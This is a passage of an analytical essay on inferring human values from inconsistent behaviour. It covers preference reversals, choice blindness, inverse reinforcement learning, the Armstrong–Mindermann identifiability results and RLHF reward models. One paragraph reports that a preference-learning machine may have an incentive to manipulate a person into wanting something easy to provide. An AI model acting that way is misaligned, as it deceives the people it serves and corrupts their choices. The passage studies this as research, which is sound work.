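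A much larger study suggests a bigger role for noise. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated a reliability of 0.61 for self-described willingness to take risks and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks. The tasks correlated with one another at 0.20 on average, close to the 0.25 expected at that reliability if they all measured the same thing. They may have agreed this closely because almost all of them were about money, while Frey's were more varied. But the tasks correlated with people's self-descriptions at only about 0.1 or less, compared with the roughly 0.39 expected if both measured the same thing. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

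The self-descriptions may not be the more accurate measure. In the same data, they were also only weakly related to how often people reported doing risky things. This is partly because people have different opportunities (someone without a car can't drive recklessly). But people may also have a stable picture of themselves as bold or cautious that has little to do with how they act. An observer who asks a woman how willing she is to take risks will probably get the same answer next year, but shouldn't expect to predict from it which lottery she will choose.

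### Does experience reveal what people really want?

Defenders of stable preferences can reply that people behave oddly in experiments because the tasks are new to them. The economist Charles Plott developed this reply in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have coherent preferences but need practice and good incentives to find out what they are, so their choices are biased at first and reveal those preferences only later.

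The economist John List found support for this among traders of sports cards and other collectibles. He studied the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. If an experimenter gives each person one of two souvenirs at random, about half should get the one they like less and swap it. Inexperienced people swap much less often than that, but List reported in 2003 that the most experienced traders showed no reluctance to swap. He also found evidence that the difference came from experience itself, and not only from people without the bias becoming traders.

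It is less clear what the traders had learned. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) distinguish uncertainty about which good one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, and suggest that the second matters more. A novice may know that she prefers the other souvenir but worry that a stranger who wants to swap knows something she doesn't. If so, experience makes her more willing to act on her preference rather than teaching her what it is. An observer can still trust an experienced trader's choices more than a beginner's.

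Other inconsistencies persist despite experience. List himself found in 2002 that professional card dealers could still value a larger set of cards below a smaller one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that arbitrary anchors kept their influence in repeated markets. Preference reversals persisted with real payments in Plott's own experiments with David Grether. Plott could say that those people needed more practice, but no result could count against his view unless he specifies how much.

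Even when people's valuations settle down, they may not have discovered values they already held. A trader who learns that a card usually sells for $40 may start offering $40 for it, whatever she would have paid before. Her offers will be consistent, but they will reflect the market more than her own taste. And people get little practice at many of the choices that matter most, such as whether to have children.

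### Answers with nothing behind them

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and he called such answers non-attitudes. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. Only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. In the simplest model that fits this figure, 30% of people have a fixed opinion and the other 70% answer at random, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

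Converse also noticed that answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more disagreement, whereas random answers would disagree equally over either gap.

The same is true of the answers of people with fixed opinions who make random errors, which is a problem for Converse's argument. In 1975 Christopher Achen argued that vague questions had caused much of the instability and that people's underlying opinions were fairly stable. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported this view in 2008 by averaging each person's answers to many questions on the same issue, which made people's positions look much more stable. Averaging can't create stable differences between people if all of them are guessing, so at least some of them must have had stable views. But a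 person with stable views on the economy in general may still have none on electric power.

Choice blindness, the effect in the swapped-photograph experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm cited, is more direct evidence that people can sincerely explain a preference they don't have. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 70 women and 50 men 15 pairs of female faces. For three of the pairs, they used a card trick to swap the photographs before asking participants to explain their choices.

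Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they mentioned only afterwards. Swaps between less similar faces were no easier to notice. Independent raters, who didn't know which faces had been swapped, judged the reasons participants gave for rejected faces to be as confident, detailed and emotional as those they gave for chosen ones. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. One picked a blonde woman, then said she had chosen her for her dark hair. Others were clearly still describing their original choice, and praised a smile when the woman in the photograph they had been given wasn't smiling.

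This doesn't show that participants had no preference. A person may find one face slightly more attractive and soon forget which it was, and little depended on the answer. But *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people also miss swaps in their choices of investments and pensions, even when researchers take account of attention and engagement. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and a colleague secretly reversed two of each person's answers to a questionnaire about moral principles, and 69% accepted at least one of the reversed answers as their own. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had originally said. In another experiment, people who had accepted a swapped face tended to pick it when they saw the pair again. So someone who makes the same choice twice may only be sticking to what she thinks she chose before.

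### Telling the explanations apart

An observer who finds two conflicting valuations can explain them in at least four ways. The person may have a fixed value and make random errors. She may have a fixed value that one way of asking systematically distorts. What she values may really depend on the context, as it did for Erna with the last apple. Or she may have no value that settles the question. The observer could test these explanations by asking the same question many times, then asking it differently, and finally showing her the conflict:

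| Explanation | Same question, many times | Different wording or method | After she sees the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random error | One answer wins | The same answer wins | She keeps her usual answer |
| Systematic bias | One answer wins | Another answer wins | She withdraws one answer |
| Value depends on context | One answer wins | The answer changes only if the context does | She keeps both and can say why |
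| No value | No answer wins, or her first one sticks | Almost any cue can change the answer | She has no reason to prefer either answer |

The first column can mislead in two ways. People remember what they said, so the observer should leave time between questions or disguise them. Someone who is indifferent will also give mixed answers, but adding a small bonus to one option can help tell the difference, as in the choice between law and music.

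The same inconsistency can have different explanations in different people. Most of the men who reversed their preferences at the roulette wheel gave way to persuasion, but two didn't. Those who gave way had probably made a mistake, or at least had no strong commitment to both answers. Lichtenstein's student is harder to classify. He gave the same kind of answer every time, so random error is unlikely, but he admitted the pattern was bad and still couldn't give up either answer.

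The last column is also the least reliable, because it depends on how people explain their own answers, and choice blindness shows that they may defend answers they never gave. The observer can check someone's explanation by using it to predict her answers to new questions. If she says she put a high price on the long shot because she was thinking about what she could sell it for, she should put a lower price on a similar bet that she isn't allowed to sell.

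## Can fixed values be worked out from inconsistent behaviour?

AI researchers have mostly tried to learn people's values from records of what they did, without asking them to explain it. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from behaviour, a reward function that would explain it.

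A machine could copy people's behaviour instead of learning their values, but it would also copy their mistakes and have little to guide it in a new situation. A machine that has learned what a driver wants from a route can plan one through a city she has never visited.

### Treating mistakes as noise

To work back from behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how people turn what they want into what they do. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person takes action a in situation s is

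P(a in s) = e^(β × Q(s,a)) / (the sum of e^(β × Q(s,b)) over every available action b)

Here Q(s,a) is the value of the action, meaning the total reward she can expect if she takes it and acts as well as possible afterwards. β measures how reliable she is. If β is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the best action. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, so she makes mistakes that lose a little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot.

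With two options and β set to 1, this is the economists' logit model again. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula independently, by assuming that the agent prefers to vary its actions.

The observer can use the formula to infer values from choices. If a woman chooses cake at lunch 80% of the time and salad 20%, and β is 1, then she values cake about 1.4 more than salad (ln(0.8/0.2)).

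This works well where people are good at getting what they want. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, a project used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' tastes in routes from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality by 16–24%. Travellers have usually made similar trips before, and a bad route wastes their own time.

It works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the woman really values salad 1 more than cake, but seeing the cake makes it 2.4 more appealing. She will take the cake 80% of the time, and the observer will conclude that cake is worth 1.4 more to her than salad. The standard error of his estimate falls from about 0.25 after 100 lunches to about 0.025 after 10,000, but the estimate is still wrong by 2.4. Now suppose half of his data come from orders she placed a week ahead, with no cake in sight,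 when she chose salad 73% of the time. Overall she chose cake about 54% of the time, so he will conclude that she hardly cares which she gets.

Sometimes the model fits so badly that the observer can tell something is wrong. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, where the car slipped sideways 40% of the time. They gave an inverse reinforcement learning method the driver's true goals and let it explain the rest of the driver's behaviour by a liking for ice, random errors or a different degree of patience. The best-fitting driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original had visited about equally often.

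But the fit was poor only because Banerjee and colleagues limited what the driver could want. If they had let the method give every move in every position its own reward, it could have fitted the driving perfectly.

### Three explanations of one lunch

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without assuming anything about how rational people are. They divide the source of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her skill and biases. The observer sees only the actions.

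Suppose a woman always orders salad when she orders a week ahead, but always takes cake when she chooses on the day. Here are three pairs of reward function and planner that would make her do this:

| What she wants | How she plans | A week ahead | On the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salad is worth 10 and cake 6 | She counts a treat double when it is in front of her | Salad, by 10 to 6 | Cake, by 12 to 10 |
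| Cake is worth 10 and salad 6 | She overestimates by 5 how much she will enjoy a healthy meal next week | Salad, by 11 to 10 | Cake, by 10 to 6 |
| Ordering salad ahead is worth 1, taking cake on the day is worth 1, and nothing else matters | She makes no mistakes | Salad, by 1 to 0 | Cake, by 1 to 0 |

If she wants salad but gives in to cake, a helpful assistant would keep the cake out of sight. If she wants cake but misjudges what she will want next week, the assistant would cancel the salad. If she enjoys both ordering the salad and eating the cake, it would leave her alone.

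Watching her for longer may not settle the matter. If she asks the café to hide the cake, she could be trying to resist temptation or misjudging next week's appetite again. If she says afterwards that she regrets the cake, that is also behaviour, and her planner may include a habit of saying what sounds sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who knows what a woman would do in every possible situation can pair any reward function with some planner that produces exactly her behaviour. They prove this with a planner that ignores the reward function and always makes her do what she in fact does. With this planner, she would behave the same way whether she wanted to eat salad, to eat cake or to be miserable.

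A machine can't protect itself by hedging between these possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from research on faulty reward signals about the shortfall between what a machine achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. The machine can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the behaviour it has observed.

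The problem gets worse if the machine can influence the person. An advertising system may push a product on people and then treat their purchases as evidence that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine may have an incentive to do this deliberately. If it assigns a small probability to the idea that whatever a person pursues after manipulation is what she really wants, its best option by its own estimate may be to manipulate her into pursuing something very easy to provide.

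### Why simplicity doesn't help

Similar problems occur throughout learning theory, and researchers usually deal with them by preferring simple explanations. Infinitely many rules fit the series 2, 4, 6, 8, but it is sensible to expect 10 next. A planner that ignores what a person wants may seem as contrived as the more complicated rules for that series, so perhaps the true pair of planner and values is the simplest one that fits the person's behaviour.

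Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. On this measure, three absurd accounts of the woman are about as simple as any account can be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner makes her do what she does regardless.
- At each moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever she wants most at that moment.
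- At each moment she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever she wants least.

Any pair that fits has to produce her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each absurd account needs only that program and a few extra lines. For example, the reward function for a woman who wants exactly what she does can run the behaviour program and give 1 point to the action it picks and 0 to all others. The error-free woman in the table, who likes ordering salad and taking cake, has a reward function of this kind.

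The true pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, it has to account for why arbitrary numbers seem to shift people's offers for chocolate more than for wine. Her behaviour includes the effects of her biases but doesn't show which parts are due to bias. If the true pair does need a longer program, a preference for simpler programs counts against it.

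Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Reversing the sign of every reward in the true pair, and having the planner reverse it back before using it, leaves the woman's behaviour unchanged and makes the program hardly any longer. If she really wants to be healthy and sometimes gives in to cake, the reversed pair describes a woman who wants to be ill but is very bad at pursuing that goal.

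Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is more complex, and their arguments for this are mostly informal. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with people's judgements about who is being irrational. They don't define the term formally, because a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such judgements contain a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour. Americans and Indians explain the same acts differently. People disagree about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have tried for thousands of years to find a simple rule for separating wants from errors, and have failed. That is fairly weak evidence, since a short program may exist that nobody has thought of. Even if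 one does, the true pair may be just as simple as the absurd ones, and simplicity still won't pick it out.

People's judgements of irrationality vary, which also raises a doubt about the set-up. If these judgements depend on culture and on the last argument someone heard, several pairs may be reasonable for one person, with no fact about which is hers.

Another objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single character and every other pair takes millions of lines. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs therefore apply only to "reasonable" languages, which they define as those needing little extra code to turn any pair into one of the absurd pairs or into its reverse. This definition doesn't simply assume the conclusion, because the operations involved are ordinary ones, such as finding the largest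 number in a list and changing a sign, which common programming languages can do in a few lines. To design a language that favours the true pair, someone would already need to know a lot about what people want and how they go wrong.

People may have something like that knowledge built in. They constantly guess what others want and when others have made a mistake, and different people's guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

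Other ways of measuring simplicity seem to do no better. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function still allows the woman who wants nothing. Limiting only the planner's complexity allows the woman who wants exactly what she does and the woman who wants to avoid it. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an account could meet this requirement by combining one absurd account for half of all situations with another for the rest. The requirement also wouldn't exclude the reversed pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, though Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof.

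### How much does an observer have to assume?

An observer can easily exclude the absurd accounts by making two assumptions. The first is that people want something and get what they want more often than they would by chance. This excludes the woman who wants nothing, the woman who always does what she wants least, and the reversed pair. The second is that people's wants concern a few general things, such as health, taste, money and time, rather than each separate moment. This excludes the woman who wants exactly what she does. Few people would object to either assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair", and hope that an observer who makes a few minimal assumptions can infer the rest from data.

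But we can't tell from these assumptions whether the woman at lunch wants salad and gives in to cake, or wants cake and misjudges her appetite, because on both accounts she wants ordinary things and often gets them. To choose between them, the observer has to assume that her plans are more trustworthy than her impulses, or the reverse, and he can't learn which from her behaviour. Modest assumptions are probably enough for drivers' routes, where people make few systematic mistakes, but they aren't enough for conflicts in which people seem to want two different things.

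A good fit doesn't show that the observer has found the right values, even if people are noisily rational. Rawat and Rust give a trivial reward function that always fits perfectly, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. For the woman who takes cake 80% of the time, that makes cake worth −0.22 and salad −1.61. These rewards would be the same whether she takes cake because she likes the taste or because she is trying to gain weight, so they don't explain her choice.

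This matters when circumstances change. Suppose someone takes a train to the sea every Saturday. A reward for being at the sea and a reward for boarding the train predict the same trips until the railway sends the train to the mountains. More varied observations can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify her rewards, up to a constant. But the proof assumes that she is noisily rational. Without an assumption like this, no number of environments is enough, because her planner could have different biases in each one.

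Economists face the same problem when they say that a policy would make people better off. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham's team found Denmark could lower this tax and raise the tax on petrol in a way that would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Denmark could test the predictions about revenue and emissions by changing the taxes. It would be harder to test whether people were better off, because that conclusion depends on assuming that people buy the cars that are best for them.

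If behaviour isn't enough, the observer might look at how a person reaches her decisions. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a very strong hand and decides to call. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that he will win. Her reward functions in these two cases are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program with clearly labelled variables, we could read the code to see which explanation was right. For a human Alice, we would first need to know what the signals in her brain mean, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain usually stores values.

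### Knowing the bias may not be enough

An observer who knows exactly which bias a person has may still be unable to work out what that person would do without it. Skalse and Abate (2025) proved this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* for people whose preferences between earlier and later rewards change as time passes, including people who discount hyperbolically.

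In their example, a woman can buy a gym membership, which is worth −1 to her, or go home, which is worth 0. If she buys it, she can exercise, which is worth −16, and then enjoy the benefits, which are worth 30. Or she can go home after all. She divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it looks better than going home. But once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home.

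What she does depends on how she deals with this conflict. If she is resolute, she keeps to her original plan and exercises. If she is naive, she buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would go home, so she never buys it. Her reward function is the same in all three cases, but an observer who didn't know about her discounting might conclude that the resolute woman enjoys exercise, the naive one likes owning gym memberships, and the sophisticated one has no interest in getting fit.

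Now suppose the observer knows that she is naive, knows exactly how she discounts, and knows that she is noisily rational with β equal to 1. He sees her buy the membership 73% of the time and, once she has it, exercise 27% of the time. At least two reward functions predict exactly this:

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits | Chance of buying | Chance of then exercising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
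| She wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 73% | 27% |
| She likes having a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |

When she is deciding whether to exercise, she counts benefits of 30 at the next step as only 15. If she dreads exercise at −16 but expects those benefits, she therefore feels the same about exercising as she would if she mildly disliked it at −1 and expected no benefits.

The best advice for her depends on which of the two reward functions is right. Suppose an assistant works out what she would do if she discounted consistently, by 10% per step. If she wants to be fit, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so she should exercise. If she just likes having a membership, she should buy it and go home. The assistant can't find out which is true by watching her at this gym, however long it watches.

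Skalse and Abate show that the same problem arises in almost any environment with a limited number of steps where people's actions affect what happens next. It occurs whenever the person discounts the next step by a different amount from the consistent person the observer assumes them to be. However, their theorem concerns behaviour in a single environment. The observer could tell the two women at the gym apart by offering them the benefits without the exercise, though that may be hard to arrange in real life.

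### Learning biases and values together

Despite these problems, researchers have tried to infer both people's biases and their values from the same data. In an early attempt, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman specified a few possible biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and planning only a few steps ahead. They then used Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each explanation as evidence comes in, to estimate a person's biases and preferences together.

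The noisy version of the lunch example shows how this can help. The woman chose cake 80% of the time on the day but only 27% of the time a week ahead. If the observer allows for an impulse that acts only when the cake is in front of her, he can correctly work out both her preference for salad and the strength of the impulse. Her advance orders imply that salad is worth 1 more than cake, since ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1. Her choices on the day favour cake by 1.4, so the impulse must be worth 2.4.

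But he got them right only because he had assumed that her advance orders were unbiased. If he had instead assumed that her choices on the day were unbiased, he would have concluded that cake is worth 1.4 more than salad and that she misjudges by 2.4 when she orders ahead. This explanation fits the data equally well.

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid listing the possible biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann, who called an early version of this work "a promising first try", describe a flexible model of the planner that starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Starting from noisy rationality is a sensible assumption if people's biases are mild, but it may lead the observer to treat a strong and consistent bias as a value.

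Banerjee and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the observer already knows what drivers want. Their method, attention-aware inverse planning, estimates only what drivers tend to notice or overlook. They tested it on 1,000 simulated drivers with different biases in how they noticed ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 trips per driver, the method recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but was less successful for parked cars. Hitting a parked car was penalised so heavily that the simulated drivers tended to pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias. The method also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in real traffic scenes, from about 12 minutes of driving each.

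These results show that an observer can estimate a bias if he knows the person's values, just as he can estimate values if he knows the bias and has varied enough observations. The results don't show that he can estimate both at once. Banerjee and colleagues leave that for future work, and they haven't tested the method on human drivers.

People stop making some mistakes as they gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding out that she likes thrillers most. They ask what a recommendation system could learn from the choices she makes before then.

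The answer depends on how the viewer learns. If all we know is that her average loss from choosing the wrong films shrinks towards zero, the system can do almost as well as she does by recommending whatever she watched last. But it may never learn how she ranks the kinds of film she doesn't watch. If she watches only thrillers, her choices don't show whether she thinks comedies are nearly as good or hates them.

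The system can learn more if she keeps making some mistakes than if she always chooses perfectly. Suppose her choices become noisily rational, with β equal to 1, and she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. Thrillers are then worth about 0.7 more to her than comedies, and comedies about 1.1 more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that estimates based on such frequencies get closer to the truth over time, as long as she learns fast enough and still chooses every option sometimes.

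But this applies only if her mistakes become random as she learns. Lichtenstein's student made the same conflicting valuations every time, and some traders have kept their biases despite years of experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that noisy rationality doesn't capture the limits of human thinking. Their results are also purely theoretical.

An observer may also never see the choices that would reveal some of a person's values. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who can choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. They proved a limit on how badly the inferred reward function can perform in a new environment. One part of the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other part depends on features of the reward that matter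 in the new environment but made no difference in any of the old ones. Villin and colleagues call this second part a bias, though it comes from missing evidence rather than from the expert. Further demonstrations can remove it only if they come from environments where those features make a difference.

They tested their method on simulated experts in 100 random mazes. When they chose the most informative mazes, 20 demonstrations worked as well as 100 did when they went through the mazes in turn. The method often chose mazes that nobody could solve. When walls blocked every goal, the expert wandered at random, which revealed that it had no preference among the other squares.

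For the same reason, watching someone eat lunch for years may reveal nothing about how she weighs her career against her friends if the two never conflict. The observer would have to see her when they do. Villin and colleagues' main results also assume that the expert is noisily rational and that the observer knows β. If she isn't noisily rational, their error bound grows in proportion to how far she falls short of the best she could do. If she falls short in the same way every time, more demonstrations won't remove that error either.

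## What do AI systems learn from inconsistent human judgements?

Chatbot developers can show people a model's answers and ask which is better, so they don't usually have to infer people's preferences from their lunches or car journeys. The developers choose the questions, but the replies are still valuations, and they can conflict in the same ways as the student's bids and choices.

### From comparisons to a score

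The usual method is RLHF, which has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts people's picks.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that it produces answers with high scores.

The second step normally uses the economists' logit formula, with scores in place of utilities. If people pick one answer over another 73% of the time, the first answer's score has to be 1 point higher than the second's. Some developers instead collect ratings on a scale such as 1 to 7 and train the reward model to predict them directly.

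The logit formula doesn't allow for ties. When Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) trained a reward model on comparisons in *Peering Through Preferences*, they left out every pair that the judge had called equal, because the model couldn't learn from it. So a rater who can't rank two answers has no effect on the scores if she says so, but if she guesses, her guess counts as much as a firm preference.

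According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, RLHF assumes that people have preferences about the answers, that the task measures those preferences, and that combining the responses recovers the truth when people disagree. Critics have mostly attacked the third assumption. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted AI to behave and rated chatbots' answers. About 49% asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached a quarter, though these figures are approximate because two people who coded the same descriptions agreed only moderately. Some who asked for truthfulness wanted claims to have sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views, so two of them could pick opposite answers and both be consistent. Many people also distinguished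 what a chatbot should do by default from what it should do on request, which a simple comparison can't record.

### What happens to the reasons

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when the data omit things that affect people's judgements, which they call "hidden context". Hidden context could be who the rater is, which criterion she is using, what day it is, or a passing error. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred to another answer.

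In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and most of its customers are well off. Suppose 80% of them would get no value from information about a grant for poorer students and a value of 1 from other advice. The remaining 20% would get 10 from the grant information and nothing from the other advice. The grant information is worth more on average (2 against 0.8), but people pick the other advice 80% of the time, so the score learned from their comparisons is about 1.4 higher for the other advice. The comparisons show how many people prefer each answer, but not how strongly. Ratings could avoid this problem, but only if everyone used the scale in the same way.

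The theorem also applies to a single person whose reasons vary, such as the headteacher who judged scholarship applicants by a different factor each day. Each applicant beats one rival two-thirds of the time and loses to the other rival equally often, so all three have the same Borda count. A reward model trained on her decisions would give Anna, Ben and Clara the same score, although she has a clear favourite every day.

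The Borda count is the same rule of adding up ranks that reversed the order of two flats when a third became unavailable. A reward model can therefore rank two answers differently depending on which other answers were in its training data, even if nobody has changed their mind about those two.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tried this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others had judged how harmless they were. The ranges revealed where the two criteria conflicted, although the data didn't record which criterion a rater had used. But a wide range could also come from one person with two conflicting values, or from people guessing.

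### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues are most concerned that people may be guessing. They think many ratings are non-attitudes, answers with no opinion behind them. They looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice, in PRISM and in a second dataset, PluriHarms. For PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find items with similar meanings and counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

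| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's own share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. For PRISM, a later check with the same similarity threshold gives 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain the difference. Some of these pairs may contain different answers to the same question, which people have good reason to rate differently. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers.

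The PluriHarms figure has a clearer problem, which is that similar requests may differ in harm by design. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two of each. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one request more harmful than the other in four of their seven pairs. By the definitions in their appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, people rated the more harmful request at least 15 points higher, as they should have.

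The strongest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person rated the same answer from the same model to the same message more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases by what they thought lay behind them:

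| Explanation | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| No real preference | 25 |
| A preference constructed on the spot | 14 |
| A mistake in doing the task | 4 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 |

These cases can't show how common such contradictions are, because the 44 include only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. The classification is also a matter of interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues used the type of content to decide the category, on the grounds that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like went into the first group, yet they take this as a sign that their categories are meaningful.

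People may have had reasons for some of these scores. PRISM showed them several models' replies to their opening message at once, so someone might give a plain greeting 100 beside three bad replies and 10 beside a charming one. This would be the joint-evaluation effect that Hsee found with dictionaries. It would still be a problem for a reward model trained only on the greeting and the score.

Three of the pairs in PluriHarms make what Ghafouri and colleagues regard as the same request in different words:

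| Request | Average harm rating for each wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where bank executives studied or what degrees they hold | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of people changed their rating of the app request by over 30 points between the two wordings, but the changes almost cancelled out. Averaging over many raters would therefore give nearly the same score for either wording, as expected if the changes are random. For the reactor request, the average moved by 15 points, and adding more raters wouldn't remove that difference. One person rated the two versions 100 and 0. But one version was about raising reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other was about getting the most power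 out of the reactor, so a rater could reasonably think the first sounds more like sabotage. Only one researcher judged which requests were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to tell how often wording matters.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that for 18.6% of requests, removing the most inconsistent raters changes whether the majority judges the request harmful. If so, developers who ignore inconsistency could be training models on the wrong verdicts.

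To measure inconsistency, they sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected from the same number of her ratings picked at random

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings in general. People with below-average ratios rated requests about 13 points more harmful than others did, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgements more lenient.

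The headline figure of 18.6% is probably too high. The study repeatedly drew five raters per request and took a majority vote on whether the harm was above 50. According to the appendix, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two.

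It is also doubtful that the ratio measures inconsistency. Li and colleagues chose requests that ranged from mild to severe, so someone who carefully distinguishes a mild privacy request from a severe one will have a higher ratio than someone who rates every privacy request 90.

The top of the scale creates a further problem, which Ghafouri and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose two people rate ten requests without making any random errors. The lenient one gives the five privacy requests 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the others 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The strict one thinks everything is 40 points worse but can't go above 100, so she gives the privacy requests 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and the others 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The lenient rater's ratio for privacy is 0.38 and the strict rater's is 0.17, because the limit of 100 reduces the spread of her privacy ratings. Removing the lenient rater as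 "less consistent" would raise the average rating from 58.5 to 77 without removing any errors.

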